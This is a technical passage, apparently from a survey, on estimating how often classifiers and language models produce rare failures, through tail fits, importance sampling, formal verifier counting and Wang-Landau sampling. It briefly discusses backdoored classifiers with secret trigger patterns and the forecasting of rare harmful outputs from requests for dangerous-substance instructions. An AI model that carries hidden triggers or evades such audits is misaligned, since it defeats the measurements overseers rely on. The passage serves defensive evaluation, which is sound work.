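The result depends heavily on the choice of curve. Suppose 1% of sampled inputs have a logit of at least 4 and 0.1% have a logit of at least 6. With an exponential tail, the share falls tenfold for every 2 logits, so the acceptance rate at a threshold of 12 is 10^−6. A normal distribution that passes through the same two points gives about 4 × 10^−8. Both curves fit the data exactly, so the investigator can't use the data to choose between them. An estimate is unreliable if it changes a lot when the investigator fits another reasonable curve or leaves out a few of the highest scores.

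The main recent tests concern language model outputs, not whether a classifier accepts OOD inputs. In *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*, Wu and Hilton (2024) studied three small transformers, with one, two and four layers. They defined eight kinds of random text, such as strings of hexadecimal characters or of Spanish word fragments. For each kind, they estimated how often the model would rank a particular token as the most likely next one.

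The reference rates came from 2^32 random texts, about 4.3 billion, and the target tokens had rates between 10^−9 and 10^−5. Each method could run the model only about 65,000 times, so direct sampling would usually have returned zero. The reference rates are also rough near 10^−9, which corresponds to about four occurrences.

One extrapolation method fits a normal distribution to the gap between the target token's logit and the highest logit. A more elaborate method uses the internal activations from which the model computes its logits. It splits each sampled activation into a part along one important direction and a remainder, then combines every first part with every remainder. This turns n samples into n² artificial ones, about 4.3 billion in this case, but assumes that the two parts are independent.

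The researchers compared these methods with two kinds of importance sampling. One makes tokens more likely if they tend to raise the target's logit, treating each position separately. The other takes a random walk through whole texts and so can exploit combinations of tokens. The table converts their average squared errors in log probability into typical factors by which an estimate was off:

| Method | 1 layer | 2 layers | 4 layers |
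|---|---|---|---|
| The same guess for every token | 13 | 14 | 14 |
| Normal distribution fitted to logit gaps | 11 | 12 | 12 |
| Recombined activations | 7.1 | 9.2 | 9.3 |
| Importance sampling, separate positions | 4.4 | 6.0 | 7.5 |
| Importance sampling, random walk | 6.1 | 5.9 | 5.3 |

Importance sampling did better than extrapolation on all three models, but even the best method was typically off by a factor of 4 or more. The errors would be somewhat larger in practice. Many raw estimates were zero, so Wu and Hilton adjusted each method's output with a formula fitted to the known rates of other tokens, which someone measuring an unknown rate could not do. Recombining activations from far more samples improved the results only up to a point, which indicates that the independence assumption limited accuracy.

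### Failures that no search can find

Wu and Hilton remain interested in extrapolation because it might assign a probability to a failure that nobody can find. Their example is a model that computes SHA-256, a cryptographic function that turns any input into a scrambled 256-bit number. Finding an input that produces a given number is computationally infeasible, so importance sampling would return zero. But treating the output as random gives a sensible estimate of the probability, 2^−256, or about 10^−77.

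The example shows that a search is not always necessary, but it works because cryptographers have good reason to treat the function's output as random. Nobody has a comparable reason for a trained classifier. Suppose someone has modified a classifier to accept one secret pattern and left its scores for all other inputs unchanged. Extrapolating from those other scores would give the same estimate as before the change, however probable the pattern is. To account for the pattern, a method would have to examine how the classifier computes its scores as well as the scores themselves.

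Parulekar and Liu (2026), in *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation*, used the same models and texts to test a method that combines splitting and extrapolation. They fit a probability distribution to the activations just before the logits and run splitting on that distribution, with the target token's lead over its nearest rival as the score. The method doesn't need to find a text that produces the token, but it does need the fitted distribution to be accurate in its tails. They traced some severe underestimates on hexadecimal text to poorly fitted tails.

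In their comparison without the adjustment to known rates, importance sampling often returned zero for the rarest tokens, while recombined activations overestimated the rates, especially for the rarest tokens. The new method was less biased, but its errors varied more from token to token. It did better than recombined activations when errors in both directions counted about equally, though the two tied on the two-layer model under one of the measures. When underestimates counted much more heavily, recombined activations did better. Parulekar and Liu suggest that cautious safety auditors may therefore prefer a method that overestimates. But an upward bias on eight kinds of random text doesn't guarantee an upper limit, and recombined activations could underestimate the rates on other inputs.

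Angell and colleagues (2026) alter a model's activations to make harmful answers more common, then use importance sampling to estimate how likely those answers are in the original model. Wu and colleagues (2026) estimate the probabilities of rare outputs without any sampling, but only for networks with random, untrained weights.

### Forecasting the worst of many queries

*Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025) extrapolates to a larger number of inputs instead of a higher threshold. A language model can answer the same query differently each time, so each query has a probability p of producing an unwanted answer. The goal is to use a small test set to predict the largest p among the many queries a deployed model will receive.

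They convert each probability into a score ψ = −ln(−ln p) and assume that the share of queries above a high score falls exponentially. If Q(n) is the score that one query in n exceeds, then

ln(1/n) = aQ(n) + b,

where a and b come from a straight line through the ten highest scores in the test.

The exponent of p, the probability that a query produces the unwanted answer, shrinks by a constant factor for every tenfold increase in queries. Suppose that among 1,000 test queries, one in a hundred has a p above 10^−3 and one in a thousand has a p above 10^−2. The exponent has fallen by a third, from 3 to 2, so it should fall by a third again with each further tenfold increase, to 1.33 for one in 10,000 and 0.89 for one in 100,000. A deployment with 100,000 queries should therefore include one that produces the unwanted answer about 13% of the time.

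Jones and colleagues tested the forecasts on Claude models, using requests for instructions on making 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. They generated 100,000 queries per substance and used sets of 100 to 1,000 queries to make forecasts for sets of 10,000 to 90,000. Forecasts for the worst query were off by an average of 1.7 orders of magnitude, or a factor of about 50. A simpler method that fitted a normal distribution to all the scores was off by 2.4 orders of magnitude. But 72% of the main method's forecasts were within a factor of ten, so a minority of very poor forecasts must account for much of its average error.

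The method underestimated the probability 34% of the time, compared with 72% for the simpler method. It was also more accurate at predicting what share of queries would exceed a given probability when none in the test set did, with an average error of about 0.8 orders of magnitude, compared with 3.3 to 4.0 for the simpler method.

The tests extended at most three orders of magnitude beyond the test set, and the test queries came from the same distribution as the later ones. Jones and colleagues did not study changes in the mix of queries or attackers who adapt. They also point out that an adversarial search can find failures too rare to matter in practice and miss common ones that it wasn't designed to find.

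An ordinary classifier gives the same input the same score every time, so it has no equivalent to sampling repeated answers. An investigator could apply the same kind of tail fit to the logits of OOD inputs, but these experiments don't show how accurate that fit would be.

### Checking the estimate

The simplest check is to repeat the estimate from new random starts. Webb and colleagues used 30 runs. Estimates from ten runs of the earlier splitting example should differ by about 30%, and a much larger spread means that the formula underestimates the error. A small spread is less informative, because every run may have missed the same pocket of accepted inputs.

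Investigators can test more directly for missed pockets of accepted inputs by planting a failure. They add a rule that makes the classifier accept a set of inputs whose total probability is known, then check whether the estimate rises by that amount. Suppose all 28 by 28 grayscale images are equally likely, and the rule accepts any image in which four chosen pixels all have values above 250. The total probability of these images is (5/256)^4, or about 1.5 × 10^−7. If the original estimate was 10^−10, the new one should be close to 1.5 × 10^−7.

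Splitting should easily find a planted failure if the added score rises gradually as the four pixels get brighter, but will probably miss it if the score jumps from low to high only when all four pass 250. Trying several versions shows how abrupt the increase can be before splitting fails. With importance sampling, whoever chooses q should not know where the planted failure is.

The investigator should also check the estimate against direct sampling at a lower threshold. Suppose the fourth level in the splitting example is a logit of 3, so the estimated rate there is 10^−4. A million direct draws should then contain about 100 inputs with a logit of at least 3. If they contain 300, the splitting estimate is already wrong at the fourth level, well before λ. Agreement supports only the first four of the ten stages. It also can't rule out a pocket like group B, since a million draws have only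 a 1% chance of including one of its members.

An adversarial search from many random starts can help find pockets of accepted inputs that splitting or importance sampling missed. If it finds accepted inputs that look nothing like the ones those methods produced, the estimate may have left out a region. The investigator can then start new runs near these inputs or extend q to cover them. If the estimate keeps changing as new kinds of input turn up, it is safer to report the upper limit from direct sampling, which is much higher but doesn't depend on having found every pocket.

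## Counting with formal verifiers

A formal verifier checks every input in a region at once, so it can't miss accepted inputs the way sampling can. However, it shows only whether the region contains a violation. Marzari and colleagues showed how to turn a series of these yes-or-no results into a count.

### Splitting until every region is pure

Their exact algorithm takes a region and does the following:

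1. Ask the verifier whether any input in the region violates the property. If none does, the region adds nothing to the count.
2. Ask whether any input in the region satisfies the property. If none does, add the region's full size to the count.
3. If both answers are yes, cut the region in half and start again with each half.

To count accepted inputs, the investigator treats z(x) ≥ λ as the violation.

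The paper's example is a tiny network with two inputs between 0 and 1, whose output should never be negative. The input (1, 0) gives −5, so at least one violation exists. A grid with steps of 0.01 has 101 × 101 = 10,201 possible inputs, and the algorithm counts 8,951 violations among them, a violation rate of 87.7%.

The algorithm saves work when large blocks lie entirely on one side of the boundary between safe and unsafe inputs. It has to keep splitting blocks that the boundary crosses, possibly down to single grid cells. With d inputs and 100 steps per input, a slanted flat boundary crosses roughly 100^(d−1) cells. That is 100 cells for two inputs, 10^8 for five and 10^18 for ten.

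### Why no efficient exact method is likely

Deciding whether a network has any violation is NP-complete, so an efficient general method for it would also lead to efficient methods for many famous problems that have no known one. Counting the violations is #P-complete, which means it is as hard as counting the solutions of any problem in NP.

The proof turns a logical formula into a network. The formula is a list of clauses, each of which needs at least one of three terms to be true. If the terms q_1, q_2 and q_3 are 0 or 1, a ReLU unit can check a clause by computing

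y = 1 − max(0, 1 − (q_1 + q_2 + q_3)),

which is 1 if any term is true and 0 otherwise. The network adds up the results for all clauses, and the sum equals the number of clauses only if the whole formula is true. If that sum counts as a violation, each solution of the formula corresponds to exactly one violation. An efficient violation counter would therefore also count the solutions of any such formula.

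This is a worst-case result, and counting may be easier for a particular trained network. But having few inputs doesn't guarantee an easy count. *Fractal Gadgets for Neural Networks* (2026) proves that counting zeros is #P-complete even for ReLU networks with one input and three units per layer, because such networks can still be deep.

Approximate counting is still hard if the error must be small relative to the count. A method that always came within a factor of two would have to distinguish a count of 0 from a count of 1, which means solving the NP-complete problem of deciding whether any violation exists. Sampling avoids this difficulty because it bounds only the absolute error. About 9,600 random draws are enough to estimate the violation rate to within one percentage point with 95% confidence, however many inputs the network has.

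### CountingProVe and its lower bound

For networks that are too large for the exact algorithm, Marzari and colleagues propose a randomized method, CountingProVe:

1. Sample violations in the current region and find their median along one input.
2. Cut the region at the median, so that each side holds about half of the violations.
3. Keep one side at random and discard the other.
4. After s cuts, count the violations in the remaining region exactly.
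5. Multiply the violation rate there by the share of the original region that remains, then by 2^s to undo the halvings, and finally by a safety factor of 2^(−β).
6. Repeat the procedure t times and report the lowest result.

Each violation survives s random choices with probability 2^(−s), regardless of where the cuts fall. The average result of a run is therefore exactly 2^(−β) times the true rate. By Markov's inequality, a nonnegative quantity exceeds k times its average with probability at most 1/k, so a single run overshoots the true rate with probability at most 2^(−β). The lowest of t runs overshoots only if all of them do, which happens with probability at most 2^(−βt). With β = 0.02 and t = 350, this is 2^(−7), or 0.8%.

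Poor cuts loosen the bound but don't invalidate it. Running the same method on the safe inputs gives an upper bound on the violation rate. Marzari and colleagues report 99% confidence for the resulting interval, but the argument guarantees only 98.4% because either bound can fail.

A small β needs many runs. For one two-input network with a true rate of 55.22%, the settings above gave an interval of 54.13% to 57.5% in 34 minutes. With β = 1.5 and five runs, the interval was 19.39% to 84.35% after 32 seconds. Most of that width comes from the safety factor, because 2^(−1.5) × 55.22% is 19.5%, close to the interval's lower end.

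### Results on the collision-avoidance networks

ACAS Xu is a collision-avoidance system for aircraft and a standard test for verifiers. It consists of 45 networks, each with five inputs and six hidden layers of 50 ReLU units. One of its safety properties is that when an intruder is distant and much slower, the score for "clear of conflict" must never be the highest of the five outputs. The property fails for 34 of the networks.

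The exact algorithm took more than three hours on networks with two inputs and two hidden layers of 32 units. It had not finished after 24 hours on networks with five or ten inputs, including every ACAS Xu network in the comparison. CountingProVe took about four hours for each of those.

In a later paper, the same group also tried plain sampling. Marzari, Corsi and colleagues (2023), in *Enumerating Safe Regions in Deep Neural Networks with Provable Probabilistic Guarantees*, drew a million random inputs for each of many ACAS Xu networks, which took about half a second per network:

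| Network | CountingProVe interval | CountingProVe time | Violation rate from a million samples |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2.1 | 0.45% to 5.01% | 246 minutes | 0.75% |
| 2.3 | 1.23% to 4.21% | 241 minutes | 1.78% |
| 2.4 | 0.74% to 3.43% | 243 minutes | 0.91% |
| 2.5 | 1.67% to 4.10% | 240 minutes | 1.81% |
| 2.7 | 2.35% to 5.22% | 240 minutes | 2.65% |

Every sampled rate lies inside the corresponding interval, which supports CountingProVe's correctness but not its usefulness. For network 2.1, the 95% confidence interval from sampling is 0.73% to 0.77%, more than a hundred times narrower than CountingProVe's. The two papers used different computers, but that can't explain the difference between half a second for sampling and four hours for CountingProVe. CountingProVe's answer is also no more certain, since its guarantee is probabilistic too.

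Marzari and colleagues convert the lower bound for network 2.7 into "at least" 23,547 violations, which is 2.35% of a grid with 1,001 values for each of two inputs. With five inputs and the same grid spacing, the same percentage would be about 2.4 × 10^13 violations, so the percentage is safer to quote.

A verifier is far more useful when there are no violations to count. The property holds for network 3.3, and a single yes-or-no query proved this in 74 seconds. CountingProVe ran for 245 minutes on the same network and established only that the violation rate was at most 2.54%. A million samples without a violation lower that bound to 3 × 10^−6, but a small region of violations could still exist.

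### Binarized networks

A year before PROVERO, *Quantitative Verification of Neural Networks And its Security Applications* (Baluta, Shen and colleagues, 2019) introduced NPAQ, a tool that obtains a guarantee on relative error by handling only binarized networks, whose weights and internal signals are all +1 or −1. This restriction lets NPAQ translate the network and the property into a logical formula whose solutions, ignoring auxiliary variables, correspond one to one with the inputs to be counted.

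NPAQ then estimates the number of solutions by adding random parity constraints, such as "an even number of pixels 3, 17 and 42 are white". Each constraint removes about half of the solutions, wherever they lie in the input space. Once few enough remain, a solver lists them all, and NPAQ doubles their number once for each constraint to get the estimate. Each step still requires solving an NP-complete problem, which is often manageable in practice but can take exponential time.

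The researchers tested NPAQ on 84 networks with up to 51,410 parameters and three hidden layers. It solved 97.1% of 1,056 counting problems within 24 hours each, and 27 of the 31 failures involved the largest network design. At the default settings, NPAQ's count is within a factor of 1.8 of the true count with 80% confidence. Counting took about 16 times as long when the permitted relative error was reduced from 80% to 10%.

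One of their experiments comes close to counting accepted OOD inputs. They shrank MNIST digits to 10 by 10 black-and-white pixels and trained networks to give a chosen label to any image containing a hidden trigger pattern. With the trigger in place, the other 96 pixels allow 2^96 images, nearly all of them static. One network gave the chosen label to 77.70% of test digits with the trigger, but to only 0.19% of all possible images with it. Even 0.19% amounts to about 1.5 × 10^26 images. Another network went the other way, with 11.96% of the test digits and 25.39% of all images. (These figures count every image that received the label, whether or not the network was confident.)

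Random sampling could have estimated the 0.19% rate with a relative standard error of 10% from about 50,000 images. NPAQ should have the advantage at much lower rates, because its running time depended little on the size of the count. But the experiments by Baluta and colleagues don't test this, because every percentage they report is above 0.1%, except one that rounds to zero.

### Finding the regions as well as their size

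A count doesn't show where the violations are, which an engineer needs to know to fix them. The Verona group's paper on safe regions introduces ε-ProVe, which splits the input space as the exact algorithm does but replaces the verifier with 3,500 random samples per region. If all the samples are safe, it records the region as safe. A region in which more than 0.5% of inputs are violations would pass this test only about once in 40 million tries.

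On ACAS Xu network 2.1, ε-ProVe found 2,462 safe regions covering 97.47% of the space in 27 seconds. The largest inputs in these tests had 22 values, for robot-navigation networks with two hidden layers of 64 units. ε-ProVe cannot rule out rare failures, because each "safe" region may contain up to 0.5% violations. *On the Probabilistic Learnability of Compact Neural Network Preimage Bounds* (Marzari, Bicego and colleagues, 2025) notes that splitting the space this way can produce too many regions to fit in memory. Its method uses an ensemble of decision trees to propose fewer, larger boxes, then tests each box with new samples.

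Preimage approximation gives proven bounds on the accepted volume instead of its exact value. The preimage of a set of outputs is the set of inputs that produce them, so the accepted inputs are the preimage of z ≥ λ. The method bounds the network's output above and below by linear functions of the input. The classifier must accept any input where the lower function is at least λ and must reject any input where the upper function is below λ. The volume of the first region is therefore a lower bound on the accepted volume, and the total input volume minus the volume of the second region is an upper bound.

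The gap between the two functions comes from ReLU units whose input can have either sign. If a unit's input z lies between −1 and 3, the upper line is 0.75(z + 1), which gives 0.75 at z = 0 even though the unit's output there is 0. Splitting the problem into the cases z < 0 and z ≥ 0 makes the unit linear in each case, so each split tightens the bounds.

*Provable Preimage Under-Approximation for Neural Networks* (Zhang, Wang and Kwiatkowska, 2023) applied this to an MNIST task that earlier preimage methods could not handle. In *PREMAP* (2024), the method took 12 seconds to prove that a pole-balancing controller chose the right action for at least 90% of a region. A lunar-lander controller took 429 seconds. *Efficient Preimage Approximation for Neural Network Certification* (Björklund, Zaitsev and colleagues, 2025) extended the method to convolutional networks and to reference distributions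 that don't weight all inputs equally. In its image tests, an attacker can choose every pixel in a patch while the other pixels stay fixed. A 5 by 5 patch in a color photograph has 75 free inputs, far fewer than the whole image. The method proves which inputs belong to each region, but in high dimensions it estimates the region's volume by sampling, so the size is not proven.

Work from 2026 has moved toward using these lists of regions during training. *Enumeration-Guided Training of Neural Hamilton-Jacobi Safety Certificates* (2026) uses them to find where a network needs correction. The final guarantee comes from a separate verification of the finished network.

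### Which OOD inputs a verifier can count

All of these methods need the region defined by a set of constraints, usually a minimum and maximum for each input variable. Nobody can write "shows no digit" in that form, because such constraints would amount to a perfect digit detector. A second network could define the region, but its mistakes would cause errors in the count.

The methods therefore count every input in a stated box that the classifier accepts with high confidence, including genuine class members. If the classifier accepts a share V of the box and class members make up a share c of it, accepted OOD inputs make up between V − c and V. In the experiment with triggers, c is negligible next to the accepted share of 0.19%. If the accepted share were also tiny, c might not be negligible, because the classifier could then be accepting only genuine class members.

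The acceptance condition has to be a constraint too. A confidence of at least 99% is a nonlinear condition on the logits, but two linear conditions can bound the count. With ten classes, confidence reaches 99% only if the largest logit exceeds every other by at least ln 99 ≈ 4.6, so counting the inputs that meet this condition gives an upper limit. A lead of at least ln(9 × 99) ≈ 6.8 over every other logit guarantees 99% confidence, so counting the inputs with that lead gives a lower limit.

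A box is enough when every input in it is OOD by definition. Suppose a classifier uses five sensor readings to decide whether a pump is running normally. Its thermometer works up to 125 °C, but a broken wire produces readings between 200 and 250 °C. The investigator can define a box with the temperature in that range and the other four readings at their usual values. If the training data contain no broken wires, every input in the box is OOD, so nobody has to label them. A single verifier query can prove that the classifier never reports "normal" there with high confidence. If it sometimes does, sampling the box estimates how often this happens, and splitting the box shows at which temperatures.

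A simple check could also use the same constraints to reject such readings before they reach the classifier. Where possible, this is usually better than counting the failures. The count is still useful to an auditor who can't change the device, or for a system, such as an aircraft, that has to keep operating on faulty readings.

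## Estimating the number of inputs at each output value

Verifiers can count accepted inputs in a small box, and splitting can estimate a very low acceptance rate at a chosen threshold. A method from statistical physics covers every threshold in one run. It estimates the output distribution ρ(z), which is the number of possible inputs that receive each output value z. Adding up ρ(z) over all z ≥ λ gives the number of accepted inputs. (That number includes genuine class members, so a person still has to label some of the sampled inputs.)

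Since logits vary continuously, researchers sort them into bins, often one logit wide, and estimate the number of inputs in each bin. They record the natural logarithm of that number, the entropy S(z) = ln ρ(z), in nats. Each additional nat multiplies the number of inputs by e, or about 2.7. The total entropy of all 28 by 28 grayscale images, weighted equally, is 4,347 nats.

### The density of states

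Physicists call ρ the density of states, the number of configurations a system can take at each energy. For example, if a system consists of 100 small magnets that each point up or down, and its energy is the number pointing up, then one configuration has energy 0, 100 have energy 1, and about 10^29 have energy 50. At temperature T, a configuration with energy E has probability proportional to e^(−E/T), so energy E has total probability proportional to ρ(E)e^(−E/T). Anyone who knows ρ can therefore work out how the system behaves at every temperature.

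In their paper on the Gradient-based Wang-Landau algorithm, Liu and colleagues treat a binary classifier in the same way, with an image in place of the configuration and its logit in place of the energy.

Random draws reveal only the most common energies. More than 99.99% of random configurations have between 30 and 70 magnets pointing up, and the configuration with all 100 up would appear about once in 10^30 draws.

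### The Wang-Landau algorithm

In 2001, the physicists Fugao Wang and David Landau published an algorithm that estimates the density of states without knowing anything about it in advance. It uses two histograms. One holds the current estimate of S, and the other, H, counts recent visits to each bin. For a classifier, it works as follows:

1. Divide the range of outputs into bins, set S and H to zero in all of them, and choose a step size ln f, such as 1.
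2. Start from any input x and propose a small change, which gives x′.
3. Move to x′ with probability min(1, e^(S(z) − S(z′))), where z and z′ are the outputs for x and x′. Otherwise stay at x.
4. Add ln f to S and 1 to H in the bin of the current input.
5. Repeat steps 2 to 4 until H is roughly flat, so that all bins have had a similar number of visits.
6. Reset H to zero, halve ln f, keep S, and start another round. Stop when ln f is negligible.

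The rule in step 3 favors outputs that the sampler has rarely visited, because their S is still low. If S stayed fixed, the sampler would visit each input with probability proportional to e^(−S(z)), and a bin with ρ(z) inputs would get a share of visits proportional to ρ(z)e^(−S(z)). The shares are equal only if S(z) is ln ρ(z) plus a constant. If S is too low for a bin, the sampler visits it too often, and every visit raises S there.

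Suppose three bins contain 1,000,000 inputs, 1,000 inputs and 1 input. Random draws would find the single input about once in a million tries. When S has its correct values of 13.8, 6.9 and 0, the sampler spends a third of its time in each bin.

The step size, ln f, has to shrink because each visit changes S by that amount. Large steps quickly build up the rough shape of S, which smaller steps then refine. Halving the step size on a fixed schedule can leave an error that stops shrinking. Physicists avoid this by eventually reducing ln f in proportion to 1/t, where t is the running time.

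Weigel (2024), in *ML the DOS*, lists Wang-Landau sampling as one of several variants of multicanonical simulation. These variants all give less weight to energies that the simulation has visited often, to produce an unbiased random walk across the whole energy range.

The algorithm determines S only up to an additive constant. For a complete input space, the known total number of inputs determines this constant. For example, if the estimated counts for 28 by 28 images add up to e^5000, subtracting 653 from every value of S gives the correct total of e^4347.

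### Why random pixel changes stall

In principle, step 2 can use any small change. Physicists often flip one magnet at random, and the equivalent for images is to give one random pixel a random value. This becomes very slow when an image needs structure to get a high score.

Suppose a network gives high logits only to images that are almost entirely black, and 95% of an image's pixels are already dark, meaning they have one of the lowest 11 of the 256 gray levels. Setting a random pixel to a random gray level darkens one of the remaining pixels with probability 0.05 × 11/256, or about once in 465 tries. About 91% of changes would brighten a dark pixel instead. The sampler rejects most of those because they lead back to common outputs, so it hardly moves.

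Liu and colleagues replace the random changes with proposals from an existing method, Gibbs-With-Gradients. The gradient of the logit with respect to the pixels gives a rough estimate of how each possible pixel change would move the logit. They multiply this estimate by the slope of S, which they get by interpolating between bins, to estimate how each change would affect S. The sampler is then more likely to propose changes that should lead to rarer outputs.

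This preference would distort the count without a correction. The probability of accepting a proposal becomes

min(1, e^(S(z) − S(z′)) × q(x | x′) / q(x′ | x)),

where q(x′ | x) is the probability of proposing x′ from x. If the sampler proposes a change ten times as often as it would propose undoing it, the last factor is a tenth.

With S fixed, this correction makes the long-run visit frequencies correct. But both S and the proposals change throughout the run. Liu and colleagues note that the two original methods have convergence guarantees, but that they have no proof for the combination.

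### Agreement with a full enumeration

They checked the sampler on a network that separates 0s from 1s in 5 by 5 black-and-white images with 99.7% test accuracy. There are only 2^25 such images, so they also ran the network on all of them. After they scaled the sampler's histogram by its highest value, it matched the enumeration almost exactly.

The distribution of inputs across output values had one broad peak around a logit of −5 that covered nearly the whole range of outputs. The researchers had expected a peak at 0, where the network is undecided, with a small peak on either side for the two digits.

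The agreement is good evidence that the code is correct, but weaker evidence about larger images, because the entropy of this space is only 17.3 nats. A 1% error in S would therefore change a count by at most 19%, which would hardly show on a logarithmic plot.

### A network for handwritten 0s and 1s

The main experiment used 28 by 28 MNIST images and a small convolutional network with 97.8% test accuracy. Positive logits stand for 1 and negative logits for 0. The real test images had logits between −20 and 12.

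Plain Wang-Landau sampling covered only logits from −55 to −53 in 60 million steps, which took about ten days. The gradient version reached a logit of 18 within two rounds. Its estimates show that most images have logits around −55 and that S falls steadily as the logit rises from there.

The sampler also supplies examples of the images at each output. Liu and colleagues collected 200 images for each five-logit range of outputs, making 50,000 pixel changes between one image and the next to avoid near-copies. They inspected the groups at the strongly negative and strongly positive ends and found no recognizable digits.

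Images with higher logits more often had black backgrounds, and Liu and colleagues suspect that the network relies on the background to recognize a 1. This is plausible, since a handwritten 1 usually has less ink than a 0. To explain why the network labels static as 0, they measured the average distance from static to real digits and found 0.312 for 0s and 0.324 for 1s. This 4% difference is weak evidence for an explanation based on distance, and they call for more rigorous experiments.

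Liu and colleagues also tried ResNet-18, a deeper network that classified every test image correctly. The first round of sampling covered logits from about −220 to −33, beyond which S drops sharply. They sampled the range from −30 to 20 separately. Each run determines S only up to a constant, so two runs can be joined only if their ranges overlap, and these don't. The results therefore don't show how many more images lie in the lower range than in the upper one. They describe this sampler as still converging and draw no conclusions from its counts.

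A run can pass the flatness check before it has found all the outputs that the network can produce. In these experiments, H counted as flat when the difference between its highest and lowest bins was smaller than the average, so a single empty bin would have made it fail. The researchers had set up 400 bins, from −300 to 100, and the convolutional network's outputs filled fewer than 80 of them. The check must therefore have skipped empty bins, including any that the run had yet to reach.

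The samples in a bin can also miss whole groups of inputs. Wang-Landau sampling moves up and down the range of output values many times, so it has more chances than splitting to reach different groups of accepted inputs. But it is still likely to miss an isolated group like group B in the earlier splitting example, because no path of gradually rising outputs leads there.

### What random static already shows

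At a logit of −55, the network assigns a probability of about 1 − 10^−24 to the image being a 0. Most possible images have logits near this value, so the network classifies nearly the entire input space as 0s with high confidence.

Direct sampling can establish this finding without a new sampler. If a hundred images of static all get logits near −55, the zero-failure limit shows with 95% confidence that at least 97% of all images do. Classifying them takes less than a second on most computers, compared with ten days for the unfinished Wang-Landau run.

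The sampler is necessary for the other class because images that the network confidently accepts as 1s are so rare in the input space that random draws would almost never include one. The output distribution lets us compare the number of inputs with positive logits to the number at other logits, which we can't do using random noise or a fooling image.

The steepness of S also affects how to interpret a count. Liu and colleagues report that images at a logit of −20 are e^2000 times rarer than those at the peak, an average drop in S of about 57 nats per unit of logit. At that slope, nearly all the images above any threshold λ lie just above it, and raising λ by 1 divides the count by about 10^24. Even a slope one-tenth as steep would divide it by about 300. A count of accepted inputs therefore consists mostly of borderline cases and means little without the value of λ.

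### A gap larger than the input space

Liu and colleagues also report that images at a logit of 18 are e^5500 times rarer than those at the peak. This can't be a converged count. The peak bin can contain at most all 256^784 images, or about e^4347, and any bin the sampler has visited contains at least one. The ratio therefore can't exceed about e^4347, so the reported exponent is too large by at least 1,153. The e^2000 figure is possible, but it comes from the same run.

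The main qualitative finding doesn't depend on these numbers. In the abstract of the version they published at ICML, a machine learning conference, Liu and colleagues mention only that both networks gave very negative logits to most unrecognizable images.

Even errors much smaller than this one would make the count badly wrong. If S is 4,000 and the estimate is off by 1%, the error is 40 nats, which changes the count by a factor of e^40, or about 2 × 10^17. To get the count right within a factor of e, the error in S has to be below 0.025%. An error that small isn't visible on a plot with an axis from 0 to 4,000, so two curves that look identical may represent very different counts.

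Ratios between neighboring bins are usually more reliable than ratios between distant ones, because errors in S accumulate over the range. If a run misestimates the change in S by 0.5 nats at each step between bins, always in the same direction, it will be off by 35 nats after 70 steps. If two classifiers' values of S at the threshold differ by 20 nats, but repeated runs of the same classifier differ by 40, the comparison gives no reason to prefer either classifier.

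### Checking a run

Some inexpensive checks would have exposed the impossible gap, and others can find subtler errors.

The simplest check on an estimate of S, the logarithm of the number of inputs in each bin, is to compare its spread with the logarithm of the number of possible inputs, which the spread cannot exceed. The variants of a single sampled image give a tighter limit. Suppose an almost black image has a logit of 18, and each pixel can shift by up to two gray levels. Each pixel can then take at least three values, so there are at least 3^784 variants, or about e^861. If about half of a random sample of these variants stay in the same bin, the bin contains at least e^860 images. Since there are about e^4347 possible images in total, S for that bin can be no more than about 3,487 nats below its peak.

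Near the peak, direct sampling provides an independent check, as it does for splitting. If a bin's estimated log count is 11.5 nats below that of the peak bin, it should contain about ten random images for every million in the peak bin.

The investigator can also run the sampler again at the end without updating S. The target then no longer changes, so the sampler follows the ordinary Metropolis-Hastings rule. If one bin gets three times as many visits as another, its S is too low by ln 3, or 1.1 nats, relative to the other bin's. Adding ln H to S in each bin, where H is the bin's visit count in this run, corrects the error. Weigel gives the same kind of update for multicanonical weights.

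Repeating the whole procedure from different starting images shows how much S varies between runs, and the investigator should report that spread in nats.

### Parallel tempering with histogram reweighting

In later work, Liu and colleagues use an older combination of two techniques. Parallel tempering collects the samples, and histogram reweighting turns them into relative counts:

1. Run several copies of a sampler, each at its own temperature T, so that a copy visits input x with a probability proportional to e^(z(x)/T).
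2. From time to time, propose that two copies at neighboring temperatures swap their inputs, and accept the swap with probability min(1, e^((1/T_1 − 1/T_2)(z_2 − z_1))).
3. Count how often each copy visits each output.
4. Divide each count by the weight e^(z/T), which undoes the preference for high scores.
5. Join the results from different temperatures where their ranges overlap.

A copy at a low temperature moves toward inputs with high scores and can get stuck near one of them. Swaps give it new starting points from a copy at a high temperature, which moves around almost freely.

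Suppose a single copy with T = 1 makes 1,000 visits:

| Output z | Visits | Weight e^z | Relative count |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 500 | 1 | 500 |
| 5 | 300 | 148 | 2.02 |
| 10 | 200 | 22,026 | 0.009 |

About 55,000 inputs have an output of 0 for each one that has an output of 10. The raw visit count at 10 is 40% of the count at 0 only because the sampler gave rare outputs so much weight.

The right temperatures depend on the slope of S. A copy spends most of its time where ρ(z)e^(z/T) is largest, which is where S falls by 1/T nats per unit of output. If S falls by 57 nats per logit, as in the MNIST experiment, a copy needs a temperature of about 0.018 to reach the middle of the range. At T = 1, it would stay among inputs that look like static.

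This approach can use existing samplers for images or text, since most already follow the weighting in step 1. Its weak point is step 5. Each join adds an error, and if two neighboring temperatures share too few outputs, their counts can't be joined reliably.

### What the sampler finds in text

For language models, Liu and colleagues use the negative log-likelihood (NLL) per token as the output, so lower values mean more confident acceptance. Under GPT-2 small, 25-token texts with an NLL below 2 mostly repeat the same few words. These texts are a counterpart to fooling images, since the model assigns them a higher probability than it does most ordinary sentences.

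Liu and colleagues also sampled inputs for their movie-review classifier, which has 91% accuracy on its own dataset. At a logit of 7 (99.9% confidence), the sampled texts were strings of unrelated words, including a few favorable ones. One begins "positive dazzling textual quilt shale funk". They conclude that the classifier responds to particular keywords rather than to grammar or sentence structure.

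Language models also allow a more direct count, because a model that writes text assigns an exact probability to every text it could write. A text of 25 tokens with an average NLL of 3 has a probability of e^(−75). If 1% of the 25-token texts the model writes have an NLL close to 3, there must be roughly 0.01 × e^75, or 4 × 10^30, such texts. The texts are sampled independently, so a binomial confidence interval applies to the 1%. This method works only for NLL values that are common in the model's own texts, and the model has to sample from its full vocabulary at each step. Rarer values still require tempering.

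### Comparing two language models

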